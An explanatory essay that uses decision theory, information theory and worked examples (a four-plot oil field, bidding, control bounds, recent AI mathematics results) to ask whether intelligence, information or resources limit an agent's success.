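# What Limits an Agent's Success: Intelligence, Information or Resources

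## What does it mean to say that something limits an agent?

In decision theory and economics, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. How well an agent does depends on how it reasons, what it knows and what resources it has. A patient may die because the doctor misread a scan, because nobody took a scan, or because the hospital had no free operating theatre. The outcome is the same in all three cases, but better training for the doctor would have helped only in the first.

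In debates about schooling, poverty, scientific research and, lately, AI, people disagree about whether a shortage of intelligence, information or resources matters most. Much of this disagreement is about words. Some definitions of intelligence are broad enough to include money and power, and people use "limit" in at least three senses, which can lead them to name different inputs as the limit in the same case.

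### The decision problem

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty with a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each pair of action and state, and a prior, which is the probability of each state before the agent observes anything. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) lists these four objects in their standard form. An information structure adds a set of possible signals and the probability of each signal in each state. The agent sees a signal and then acts.

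Suppose also that the agent can take only some of the actions, a feasible set $F$, and that it follows a rule $\pi$ for getting from a signal to an action. Its expected result is

$$V(\pi,\sigma,F)=\sum_{s}\rho(s)\sum_{d}\sigma(d\mid s)\,u(\pi(d),s),\qquad \pi(d)\in F,$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the prior probability of state $s$, $\sigma(d\mid s)$ is the probability of signal $d$ in that state, and $u$ is the utility.

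Each input affects a different part of this formula. Resources widen $F$. They include money, equipment, computing power, time, and the authority or trust that leads other people to act on an agent's word. Information sharpens $\sigma$. Intelligence, which is how well an agent uses what it has observed to choose among the actions open to it, improves $\pi$. A perfect reasoner already picks the feasible action with the highest expected utility after every signal, so extra intelligence adds nothing.

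The statistician David Blackwell gave "sharper" an exact meaning. One signal is at least as sharp as a second if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that somebody could produce it from the first by adding random noise, without looking at the state of the world. Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Multi-agent decision making*, is that this holds exactly when every agent who updates by Bayes' rule does at least as well with the first signal, whatever the decision problem. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. If one survey is good on depth and another is good on location, which is better depends on what the agent has to decide.

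### Four plots of land

One of four plots holds oil worth 100, and each is equally likely to be the one. A drill costs 20 and can make only one hole. An agent that can afford one drill and doesn't know which plot has the oil finds it one time in four, so it makes 25 − 20 = 5 on average. If it knows the plot, it makes 80. An agent that doesn't know the plot but can afford four drills can use them one at a time and stop when it finds oil. It needs 2.5 drills on average, which cost 50, so it makes 50 on average.

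The same arithmetic gives the average profit for smaller budgets, and for a cheaper survey that only narrows the field to two plots:

| Drills the agent can afford | No survey | Survey leaves two plots | Survey shows the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 15 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 80 |

The value of information is the expected result of the best choice made after an observation, minus that of the best choice made without it. For the complete survey, this value is 0, 75, 65, 50 and 30 down the rows. Two inputs are complements if having one makes the other worth more, and substitutes if having one makes the other worth less. The complete survey and the first drill are complements, because a map is useless to an agent that cannot drill, while the survey and every later drill are substitutes. The partial survey is worth 0, 25, 55, 40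 and 20, so its value more than doubles between the first drill and the second, and more money begins to replace it only after the second.

This makes it hard to divide the credit between the money and the survey, because the split depends on which came first. An agent that goes from one drill and no survey to four drills and the complete survey gains 75. If the money came first, 45 of the gain came with the money and 30 with the survey, but if the survey came first, all 75 came with the survey and the money added nothing.

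There is no general rule about whether more options make information more valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) finds that an extra action makes information more valuable to an agent if and only if it makes the agent more sensitive to information (roughly, if news changes its choice more readily). An extra action may or may not do that. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) identifies the case in which a systematic comparison does exist: the agent receives a second, separate choice alongside the original one and adds the two payoffs together. A second field with its own drill would fit this case, but a second drill for the same field would not.

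Intelligence matters when the survey arrives as raw seismic data, because the agent has to interpret it. An agent that has the data but can't read them drills at random and makes 5, as does an agent that has the skill but no data. An agent with both makes 80. The data and the skill are therefore strong complements, since each adds 75 when the agent has the other and nothing when it doesn't.

Money and intelligence can be complements too. Suppose an agent has four drills but cannot remember where it has dug, so it picks a plot at random each time. It averages about 14 instead of 50. Remembering the dry holes would add about 36 to its average, but would add nothing for an agent with one drill.

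Money and information are also harder to separate than the formula implies. If the agent had to commit to all four holes at once, it would pay 80 and keep 20. The other 30 comes from seeing the result of each hole before paying for the next, so part of what the larger budget buys is information.

Pieces of information can also substitute for one another. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example from Acemoglu and colleagues in which an online platform pays two users for data about themselves. The users are similar, so either one's data reveal something about both, and each user asks for less once the other has shared. When the correlation between them is above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both sets of data than it would for one alone.

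### What counts as intelligence

The prospector's skill at reading data is easy to tell apart from its money because the example was built that way [sic].

 Several well-known definitions of intelligence run the two together.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed ten psychologists' definitions into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Applied to people and firms with the resources they already have, this definition makes it almost meaningless to ask whether intelligence matters more than money. Money and friends in high office both help an agent achieve its goals in most environments, so both would count as intelligence, and intelligence would matter more by definition. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that by this standard, Stalin was the most intelligent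 person who ever lived.

Legg and Hutter's mathematics is more careful than the sentence. In it an agent is only a function from the history of its observations, rewards and actions to its next action, and its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. A bank balance is part of the environment, not the function, so two agents that face the same environments start equally rich.

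If the aim is to compare intelligence with resources, it makes more sense to count computing power as a resource, since it lets an agent carry out calculations that were not feasible before. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", because nobody would rate a rat with human-level learning above a human because its brain is smaller. Under their definition, an agent with a faster computer inside it can therefore score higher without any better method.

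The same paper has a good example of how a more intelligent player can be less successful. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "Yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer in that round. The sensible player reasons well but lacks this fact, while a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might answer "No" and live.

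Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, started from results instead. Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and ask how improbable it is that a random pick would do as well. Optimization power is that improbability in bits:

$$\text{optimization power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

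If we ignore the cost of drills, ending up with the right plot out of four counts as 2 bits, whether the agent read a survey, dug up the whole field or got lucky. One reader objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Another called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when somebody buys a phone that clever engineers designed.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as bits divided by the resources used, not as raw bits. The economist Robin Hanson thought that this made little sense and suggested a production function, which gives output as a function of every input and so shows how much output rises with a little more of each. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that the division is naive. A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion operations has the same ratio as a mind that gets 40 bits from one trillion, yet the two are probably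 not equally well designed. But a measure of intelligence has to account for resources, or natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers, who could have done far better with 3.85 billion years and as many experiments. The proposal still gives a way to compare two agents with the same resources, since the more intelligent is the one that does better.

In the narrower sense, intelligence is the quality of the rule $\pi$ when the signal and the feasible set stay the same. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, which also separates it from the other two inputs. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses his definition alongside Legg and Hutter's. Whether intelligence,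 information or resources matter more is an open question only if intelligence has this narrower sense. But intelligence in this sense is harder to measure, because real agents seldom have the same information and resources.

### Three meanings of "limit"

Calling information the limit on a prospector may mean that information has the highest marginal return, which is the gain from adding a little of one input while the others stay fixed. For an agent with one drill and no survey, a second drill adds 10 and the partial survey adds 25. But comparing these returns requires a common unit for the inputs, and a drill and a partial survey are not obviously equal amounts of input. Economists usually use market prices. Yudkowsky objects that somebody still has to do the valuing, and that prices inside a human economy don't help us judge how intelligent the whole economy is. Marginal returns can also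 understate the value of a combination. The second drill and the partial survey add 65 together, but their separate gains sum to only 35.

A different claim is that information sets the ceiling. The ceiling an input sets is the most the agent could achieve if that input stayed at its current level and everything else were unlimited. Without a survey, a prospector can make at most 50, however rich and clever it is. If drills are the fixed input, the ceiling is 80 with one drill and zero with none.

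In a third sense, the limit is the input that explains most of the differences between actual agents. Suppose a hundred prospectors have no surveys. Half can afford one drill and average 5, while the other half can afford four and average 50. Money explains the entire gap between the two groups, and information explains none of it because nobody has any, even though a complete survey would raise every prospector to 80. Statistical studies of who succeeds mostly measure a limit in this third sense, and their results depend on how much each input happens to vary in the group. Yudkowsky makes this point about intelligence, arguing that figures for the market value of IQ come only from differences among humans and so leave out the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

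### Bottlenecks and the generalized mean

Whether a scarce input merely deserves attention or actually sets a ceiling depends on how well other inputs can make up for it. The generalized mean expresses this with a single number, the exponent $p$:

$$M_p(x,y)=\left(\frac{x^p+y^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ it is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ goes to 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p=-1$, and approaches the smaller of the two inputs as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Suppose an agent has 4 units of one input and 1 of the other, and the 4 then grows:

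| Mean | Inputs 4 and 1 | Inputs 100 and 1 | First input grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |
| Geometric | 2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| Harmonic | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the scarce input is a bottleneck, meaning that it caps the result however much there is of the other input. Dario Amodei (2024) introduces the "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace* with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing from more pilots. People tend to overlook the geometric mean. With inputs of 4 and 1, a small addition to the scarce input raises the result four times as much as the same addition to the plentiful one, so the scarce input is the limit in the first sense, even though it sets no ceiling on the result.

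The term "complements" has two senses here. When the exponent is below 1, more of one input raises the marginal return on the other, so the two are complements as defined above. Economists call inputs "gross complements" only when the exponent is negative, which is when the ceiling appears, and "gross substitutes" when it is between 0 and 1. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes in both senses. As the exponent goes to infinity, the mean approaches the larger input, which is 4 in the example.

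Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the economy with a weighted version of this formula, using intelligence and physical production as the two inputs. Their reasoning starts from what roboticists call effectors, which are things that change the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence reduces waste in how effectors are used, and once no waste remains, more intelligence can't improve their use any further. With a negative exponent, output therefore levels off as intelligence grows while physical production stays fixed.

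The conclusion depends on the exponent, which is the weak point. Kording and Marinescu take theirs from estimates of how labor and capital replace each other in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to how intelligence and physical means replace each other. The exponent's size matters as much as its sign. With equal weights, the ceiling is $2^{-1/p}$ times the scarce input. This is twice that input at $p=-1$ but 1,024 times at $p=-0.1$, which would hardly constrain any agent.

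No single exponent fits the oil field, either. Without a drill, the complete survey is worthless, as it would be under the minimum. Once the agent has one drill, the complete survey makes more money useless, as it would be under the maximum, but the partial survey makes a second drill more valuable. An exponent estimated from agents with one set of means can be badly wrong for agents with another.

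## How much is information worth to an agent that reasons perfectly?

An agent that reasons perfectly can do better only by observing more or by gaining resources, so if its resources are fixed, any improvement must come from information. How much a piece of information is worth depends on what the agent wants and what it can do with its resources.

### What a survey is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, published a formula for the value of information. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint it with a worked example. If $F$ is again the set of feasible actions, the formula is

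$$\text{value}=\sum_{d}P(d)\,\max_{a\in F}E[u(a,s)\mid d]\;-\;\max_{a\in F}E[u(a,s)].$$

Here $P(d)$ is the probability, before looking, that the agent will observe $d$. The first term is the expected result of choosing after the observation, and the second is the expected result of choosing without it.

For an agent with one drill in the four-plot oil field, a perfect survey was worth 75. A survey that points to the right plot 70 percent of the time, and to each wrong plot 10 percent of the time, is worth less. The agent drills where the survey points and finds oil worth 70 on average. Drilling costs 20, so its average profit is 50, compared with 5 without a survey. This survey is therefore worth 45, which is also the most an agent interested only in average profit should pay for it.

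Information is worth something here only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent already gives plot A a 55 percent chance of holding the oil and each of the other three plots 15 percent. A cheap survey is right half the time and otherwise points to one of the three wrong plots at random. If it points to plot B, the chance that B holds the oil rises from 15 to 35 percent, and the chance for A falls from 55 to 42 percent. The agent still drills at A, as it would have without the survey. The same is true if the survey points to C or D, so the survey is worth nothing. A survey that was right 70 percent of the time would change the agent's choice whenever it pointed to another plot, and would be worth 15.

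Howard's example shows how much two relevant facts can differ in value. A company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost it or what its rivals will bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company earns its bid minus its cost if its bid is the lowest.

| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
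|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half the cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just under it, if it is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under the rival bid, if that is above the cost | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as knowing its own cost. Learning the cost changes the company's bid by at most a quarter, whereas learning the rival bid tells the company almost exactly the highest price at which it can still win. The two facts are weak complements, since together they are worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

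All these values are averages, and information can make a particular result worse. With probability 7/32, a company that knows its cost earns less than it would have by bidding 5/4. For instance, a low cost leads the company to lower its bid, but if the rival bid is high, it would have won the contract at 5/4 anyway. A bid of 5/4 always covers the cost, but a company that undercuts a known rival bid without knowing its own cost loses money with probability 1/16.

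### Why a lone agent never expects to lose by looking

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) includes Ayer's example of a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus everything else the bettor knows. On the theory Ayer was criticizing, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are correct, even though nobody would want to bet using the first.

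The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note. He proved that an agent expects to do at least as well by making a free observation before it acts as by acting at once.

The proof is short. Let $f(a,d)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ once the agent has observed $d$. An agent that doesn't look has to take the same action whatever $d$ would have been. Let $a_0$ be the best action for such an agent. An agent that looks can still take $a_0$ after every observation, so its best action after each $d$ is worth at least $f(a_0,d)$. Multiplying by the probability of each observation and adding up gives

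$$\sum_d P(d)\max_a f(a,d)\;\ge\;\sum_d P(d)\,f(a_0,d)\;=\;\max_a\sum_d P(d)\,f(a,d).$$

The left side is the expected result with the observation, and the right side is the expected result without it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the right side the maximum of an average and the left side an average of maxima. In the oil field with one drill, each plot makes an average of 5 over the four possible reports of a perfect survey, so the maximum of the averages is 5. But after each report one plot makes 80, so the average of the maxima is 80. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best, or tied for best, after every possible observation, as it was with the cheap survey.

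According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey proved such a result before Good did, but his note stayed unpublished until Brian Skyrms found it in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Torsell also describes two related arguments that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. In one, Hosiasson assumed that a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and showed that having more information then yields at least as much actual gain over a series of bets as having less. In the other, she dropped that assumption and showed only that the bettor would expect to gain at least as much.

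Good's theorem also concerns the agent's own expectations. Suppose an agent believes that a survey is right 70 percent of the time, but it is right only 10 percent of the time. The agent drills where the survey points and loses 10 on average, although a random hole would have made 5 on average. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because the agent reasoned perfectly from a false belief about the survey.

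The theorem also assumes that making the observation and working out what it means use no time or other resources. The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to panic at bad news may have good reason not to open a letter that might contain it. Finally, the theorem covers only a lone agent, because other agents who know what it has learned may change their behavior and leave it worse off.

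Finally, looking must not change what the actions lead to. In Schwarz's example, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary of the novel would reveal the villain and spoil the suspense, so the reader is right to refuse it. A defender of the theorem can answer that reading a spoiled novel and reading a fresh one are different actions. The theorem then holds, but it excludes every case in which not knowing is part of what the agent enjoys.

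A stranger example involves two boxes and a reliable predictor. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that it wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. At first, the agent thinks both predictions equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this, so it takes the black box, which by its earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents on average. Looking changes the agent's beliefs about the boxes, even though the weather is irrelevant to them. Schwarz's argument assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an action only by what it would cause. Such cases are rare outside philosophy, and the theorem holds for an agent alone with an oil field.

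### Choosing between two surveys

Good's theorem compares gathering information with not gathering it, but an agent that can run only one of two surveys needs to know which is better. It might hope to find out by measuring how much information each contains.

The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Entropy is 0 if the agent is certain of $X$, and 2 bits if $X$ is one of four equally likely plots. The mutual information between a survey and the location of the oil is the average drop in entropy when the agent reads the survey. A survey that narrows the location to two equally likely plots provides 1 bit. The survey that is right 70 percent of the time leaves 1.36 bits of entropy, so it provides 0.64 bits.

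| Survey | Mutual information | Value with one drill | Value with two drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70 percent of the time | 0.64 bits | 45 | 39 |
| Leaves two plots | 1 bit | 25 | 55 |
| Shows the plot | 2 bits | 75 | 65 |

An agent with one drill should prefer the survey that provides 0.64 bits to the one that provides 1 bit, because the first gives it a 70 percent chance of finding the oil and the second only 50 percent. An agent with two drills should prefer the 1-bit survey, because it leaves only two plots and the agent can drill both. So an agent's resources affect which information is better, as well as how much it is worth. Bits are a poor guide to value in general. The cheap survey provided about 0.17 bits but was worth nothing, because it never changed the agent's choice.

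By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as good as another for every goal and every set of resources only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning a copy with added noise.

A garbling can't be better than the original, because an agent with the original can produce the garbling itself. An agent with a perfect map, for example, can produce the 70 percent survey by keeping the map's answer with probability 60 percent and otherwise picking one of the four plots at random. This gives the right plot 60 + 10 = 70 percent of the time. The agent can therefore do anything with the map that it could do with the survey. Neither of the two imperfect surveys is a garbling of the other, since each is better for some budget.

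The converse, which is less obvious, is that if signal 2 is not a garbling of signal 1, signal 2 is strictly better in some decision problem. The proof uses a game in which the agent has to announce a reading of signal 2. A table of the probability of each announcement in each state of the world describes the agent's behavior. An agent that sees signal 2 can reproduce signal 2's own table by announcing what it sees, but an agent that sees only signal 1 can produce only garblings of signal 1. The tables of those garblings form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two is also in the set, and signal 2's table lies outside it. Because the set is also closed, a flat boundary separates it from signal 2's table. After an adjustment for the prior, the coefficients of that boundary give payoffs for which the agent with signal 2 earns more.

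### Does information cap what an agent can bring about?

The value of a bit depends on the goal, but when the goal is to make a system more predictable, that value has a general limit. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved this limit while studying control systems, such as thermostats and autopilots.

A controller can make an outcome more predictable without observing anything. Earplugs reduce noise whatever the noise happens to be, whereas noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control, but "blind" and "sighted" are easier to remember. Let $X$ be the state of the system before the agent acts, $A$ the action and $Y$ the state afterwards. The inequality that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove is

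$$H(X)-H(Y)\;\le\;\Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}}+I(X;A).$$

The left side is the reduction in entropy that the agent achieves. $I(X;A)$ is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, or how much an onlooker could learn about the starting state by watching the agent act. It is zero for a blind agent. The remaining term is the largest reduction that a blind agent could achieve from any starting distribution. It accounts for systems whose entropy falls on its own or after an action that doesn't depend on the starting state. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* states that each bit a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind control could remove.

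The proof groups cases by the action the agent took. In the group where it took action $a$, a blind agent that always took $a$ would turn the same distribution of starting states into the same distribution of outcomes. Entropy therefore falls by at most the blind maximum within each group. Averaging over the groups gives $H(Y\mid A)\ge H(X\mid A)-\Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}}$, where the bar means that the onlooker knows the action. An onlooker who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain, so $H(Y)$ has the same lower bound. Subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the inequality, because $H(X)-H(X\mid A)$ is the mutual information.

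In the simplest example, the system is a single random bit that the agent can leave alone or flip. A blind agent cannot make the bit more predictable. An agent that sees the bit can always turn it into 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the agent's sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and the agent removes 0.53 bits of entropy. In both cases the agent reaches the limit.

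An agent often falls well short of it. Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the agent then enters a string of its own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. If they don't, it outputs the string it picked. The agent wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind agent can do no better than enter the same string every time, such as 11111. The output 00000 then has probability 2/32 and 11111 never appears, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. An agent that sees the first bit can copy it and guess ones for the rest. Each further bit it sees doubles its chance of a match.

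| Bits the agent sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction | Largest reduction the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The blind term in this game is 1 bit. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, each with probability one half, an agent that always entered 11111 would turn both into 00000 and remove all 1 bit of entropy.

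The fifth bit lowers the entropy by 2.83 bits, much more than one. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each bit. The first four bits achieved little because a guess with one wrong digit is as useless as a guess with five. Information can have increasing returns whenever an agent needs all the pieces before it can act on any of them.

The blind maximum has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose a harsher version of the game in which a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 other strings at random. If the computer initially picks between just two strings, the starting entropy is 1 bit. An agent that sees which string it picked removes that bit. A blind agent guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits, a reduction of −2.5 bits. If that were the baseline, the inequality would imply that the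 sighted agent must raise the entropy by at least 1.5 bits, but it lowers it by 1 bit. The correct baseline is a reduction of 0 bits, which a blind agent achieves when the starting string is certain.

### The password

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can add. He conjectured that the answer is one, as in the inequality, but he measured optimization differently, by how much an onlooker could learn about an agent's randomly chosen goal from the outcome of its actions. An agent that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes on demand has 10 bits of optimization. The agent that can flip a random bit fits the conjecture. If it can't see the bit, the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever its goal. Seeing the bit lets it choose the result, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimization.

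Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also enters the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs all zeros. A sender who doesn't know the password guesses it correctly with probability $2^{-50}$, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. A sender who has seen the password can transmit all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization.

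This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which concerns how predictable the outcome is, while Wentworth's measure concerns how many different outcomes the agent can choose among. Without the password, the output is almost certain to be zeros whatever message the sender wanted to send. The output therefore already has almost no entropy, and knowing the password can hardly reduce it further. But by Wentworth's measure, a sender without the password has almost no control over the outcome.

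The example also shows how information and resources combine. The million bits of capacity come from the channel, which is a resource, and the password would be worthless if the channel carried nothing. An agent that hasn't seen an $n$-bit password can still guess it and act on the guess, which succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. This suggests that $n$ bits of observation might multiply an agent's influence by at most about $2^n$. But the rule can't be that simple, because in the random-bit example a single observation raises the agent's optimization from zero to one bit.

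A little information can have large effects even where nobody has built a lock. The name of the catalyst that lets a factory make ammonia from nitrogen takes few bits to write down, but it has had enormous effects on farming and the manufacture of explosives. The comparison with a lock is imperfect because a fact like this can summarize a great many experiments. A short message may therefore be powerful for an agent that receives it, even if its contents took a lot of work to discover.

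### From predictable outcomes to good ones

An outcome can be predictable and still bad, as when an agent drills the wrong plot every time. Touchette and Lloyd regard the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

Replacing entropy with expected utility in their inequality doesn't work. Some combination of starting state and action produces the largest possible gain in utility, and a blind agent that started in that state and took that action would get it. Because the baseline allows any starting distribution, it already equals the most any agent could gain, so the inequality holds no matter how much information the agent has.

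A generalization from 2026 gets around this by giving the agent a target distribution over outcomes. The agent's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the distribution of outcomes it produces, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only if they match. The theorem compares the agent with the best blind agent in the same situation, with the same starting distribution. The agent's loss can be lower than the blind agent's by at most the mutual information plus a correction term. If the agent hits the target exactly, the correction is zero, and the agent must have at least as many bits of information as the best blind agent's loss. The target can also be spread over several outcomes. A good poker player, for example, sometimes wants to raise, call and fold with particular probabilities, and an agent that minimized entropy would play too predictably.

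In one example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is not. Staying at home counts as a failure. The best blind agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and its loss is 1 bit. An agent that always chooses correctly therefore needs at least 1 bit of information about the weather, and 1 bit is enough.

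A blind agent that always stays at home turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather into a certain outcome. An agent that goes out correctly equipped 99 percent of the time leaves 0.08 bits of entropy, so it reduces entropy by less than the blind agent does. The older inequality therefore can't rule out that the successful agent knows nothing about the weather.

### How much an optimal agent must know

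Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers a single action, but most goals take many steps. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent in a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. In each state, every action has some probability of leading to each of the other states, and the agent earns a reward that depends on the state it is in. The agent can always see the current state, but it may not know these probabilities. Before it has any evidence, every possible set of probabilities is equally likely.

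They prove that the optimal policy, which is the best action to take in each state, contains exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the world. Swapping the effects of the actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is, so each of the $m^n$ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Finding out which one is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed period, average reward over the long run or discounted future reward.

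With 1,000 states and four actions, this comes to 2,000 bits. A full description of the same world needs nearly four million separate probabilities. An agent with a single goal can therefore act perfectly while knowing very little about its world. An agent that reliably acts optimally in whatever world it enters needs those 2,000 bits, though they could come from its designers instead of its own observations. The number of bits doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain, since an agent may need to observe a great deal to find out which of two actions is slightly better.

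An agent with many goals needs to know much more. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's behavior. The model must be more accurate if the agent performs better or takes on more complex goals.

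## How much can better thinking get out of the same information?

A perfect reasoner learns nothing from a mathematical proof. The axioms already settle whether the theorem is true, so the reasoner has zero bits of uncertainty about it before anyone writes the proof. Real agents can have every relevant fact and still not know the answer, and better thinking can then reduce their uncertainty, as a new observation can in other cases.

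### Problems with no missing facts

In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules fix the result of every line of play. A program that followed every line to the end would always choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. The program already has all the information and a correct method, but it needs either vastly more computing time or a faster method.

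In mathematics too, the AI results of 2026 show how much people had not yet worked out from facts they already had. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models in about 41 days. OpenAI's agents had needed about 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

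Most of the results took much less computing. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result used about three hours of ordinary computing on average, and that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so the model did more than find odd cases that people had overlooked.

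Many of the ingredients were already in print. One paper in the release proves that the zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes, has no zeros in a whole strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. Its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

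These results don't completely separate intelligence from resources. Three hours of computing is little compared with the careers that people had spent on some of the same problems, but training the model took far more computing. About nine in ten of the problems also remained unsolved. A proof, like a survey, is useful only for what it lets somebody do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find some.

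### Settling for good enough

An agent that can't think everything through needs some way to limit its thinking. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, proposed a theory of choice for agents with limited information and ability to calculate, an approach now called bounded rationality. Such an agent chooses among the actions it has thought of, which may be far fewer than the actions open to it. It can't use a plan that hasn't occurred to it, just as it can't use one it lacks the resources to carry out. But it can find plans it has missed by thinking more.

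Simon's agent also sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. Somebody selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer at or above that price. In Simon's 1953 draft, the level rises if the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls if they are scarce.

Searching selectively can save a great deal of thought. Simon tried it on two chess positions. In each, there were about $10^{24}$ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. He looked for a clearly won position, picked a move that might lead to it, and checked the opponent's replies, dropping the move if any reply let the opponent escape. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

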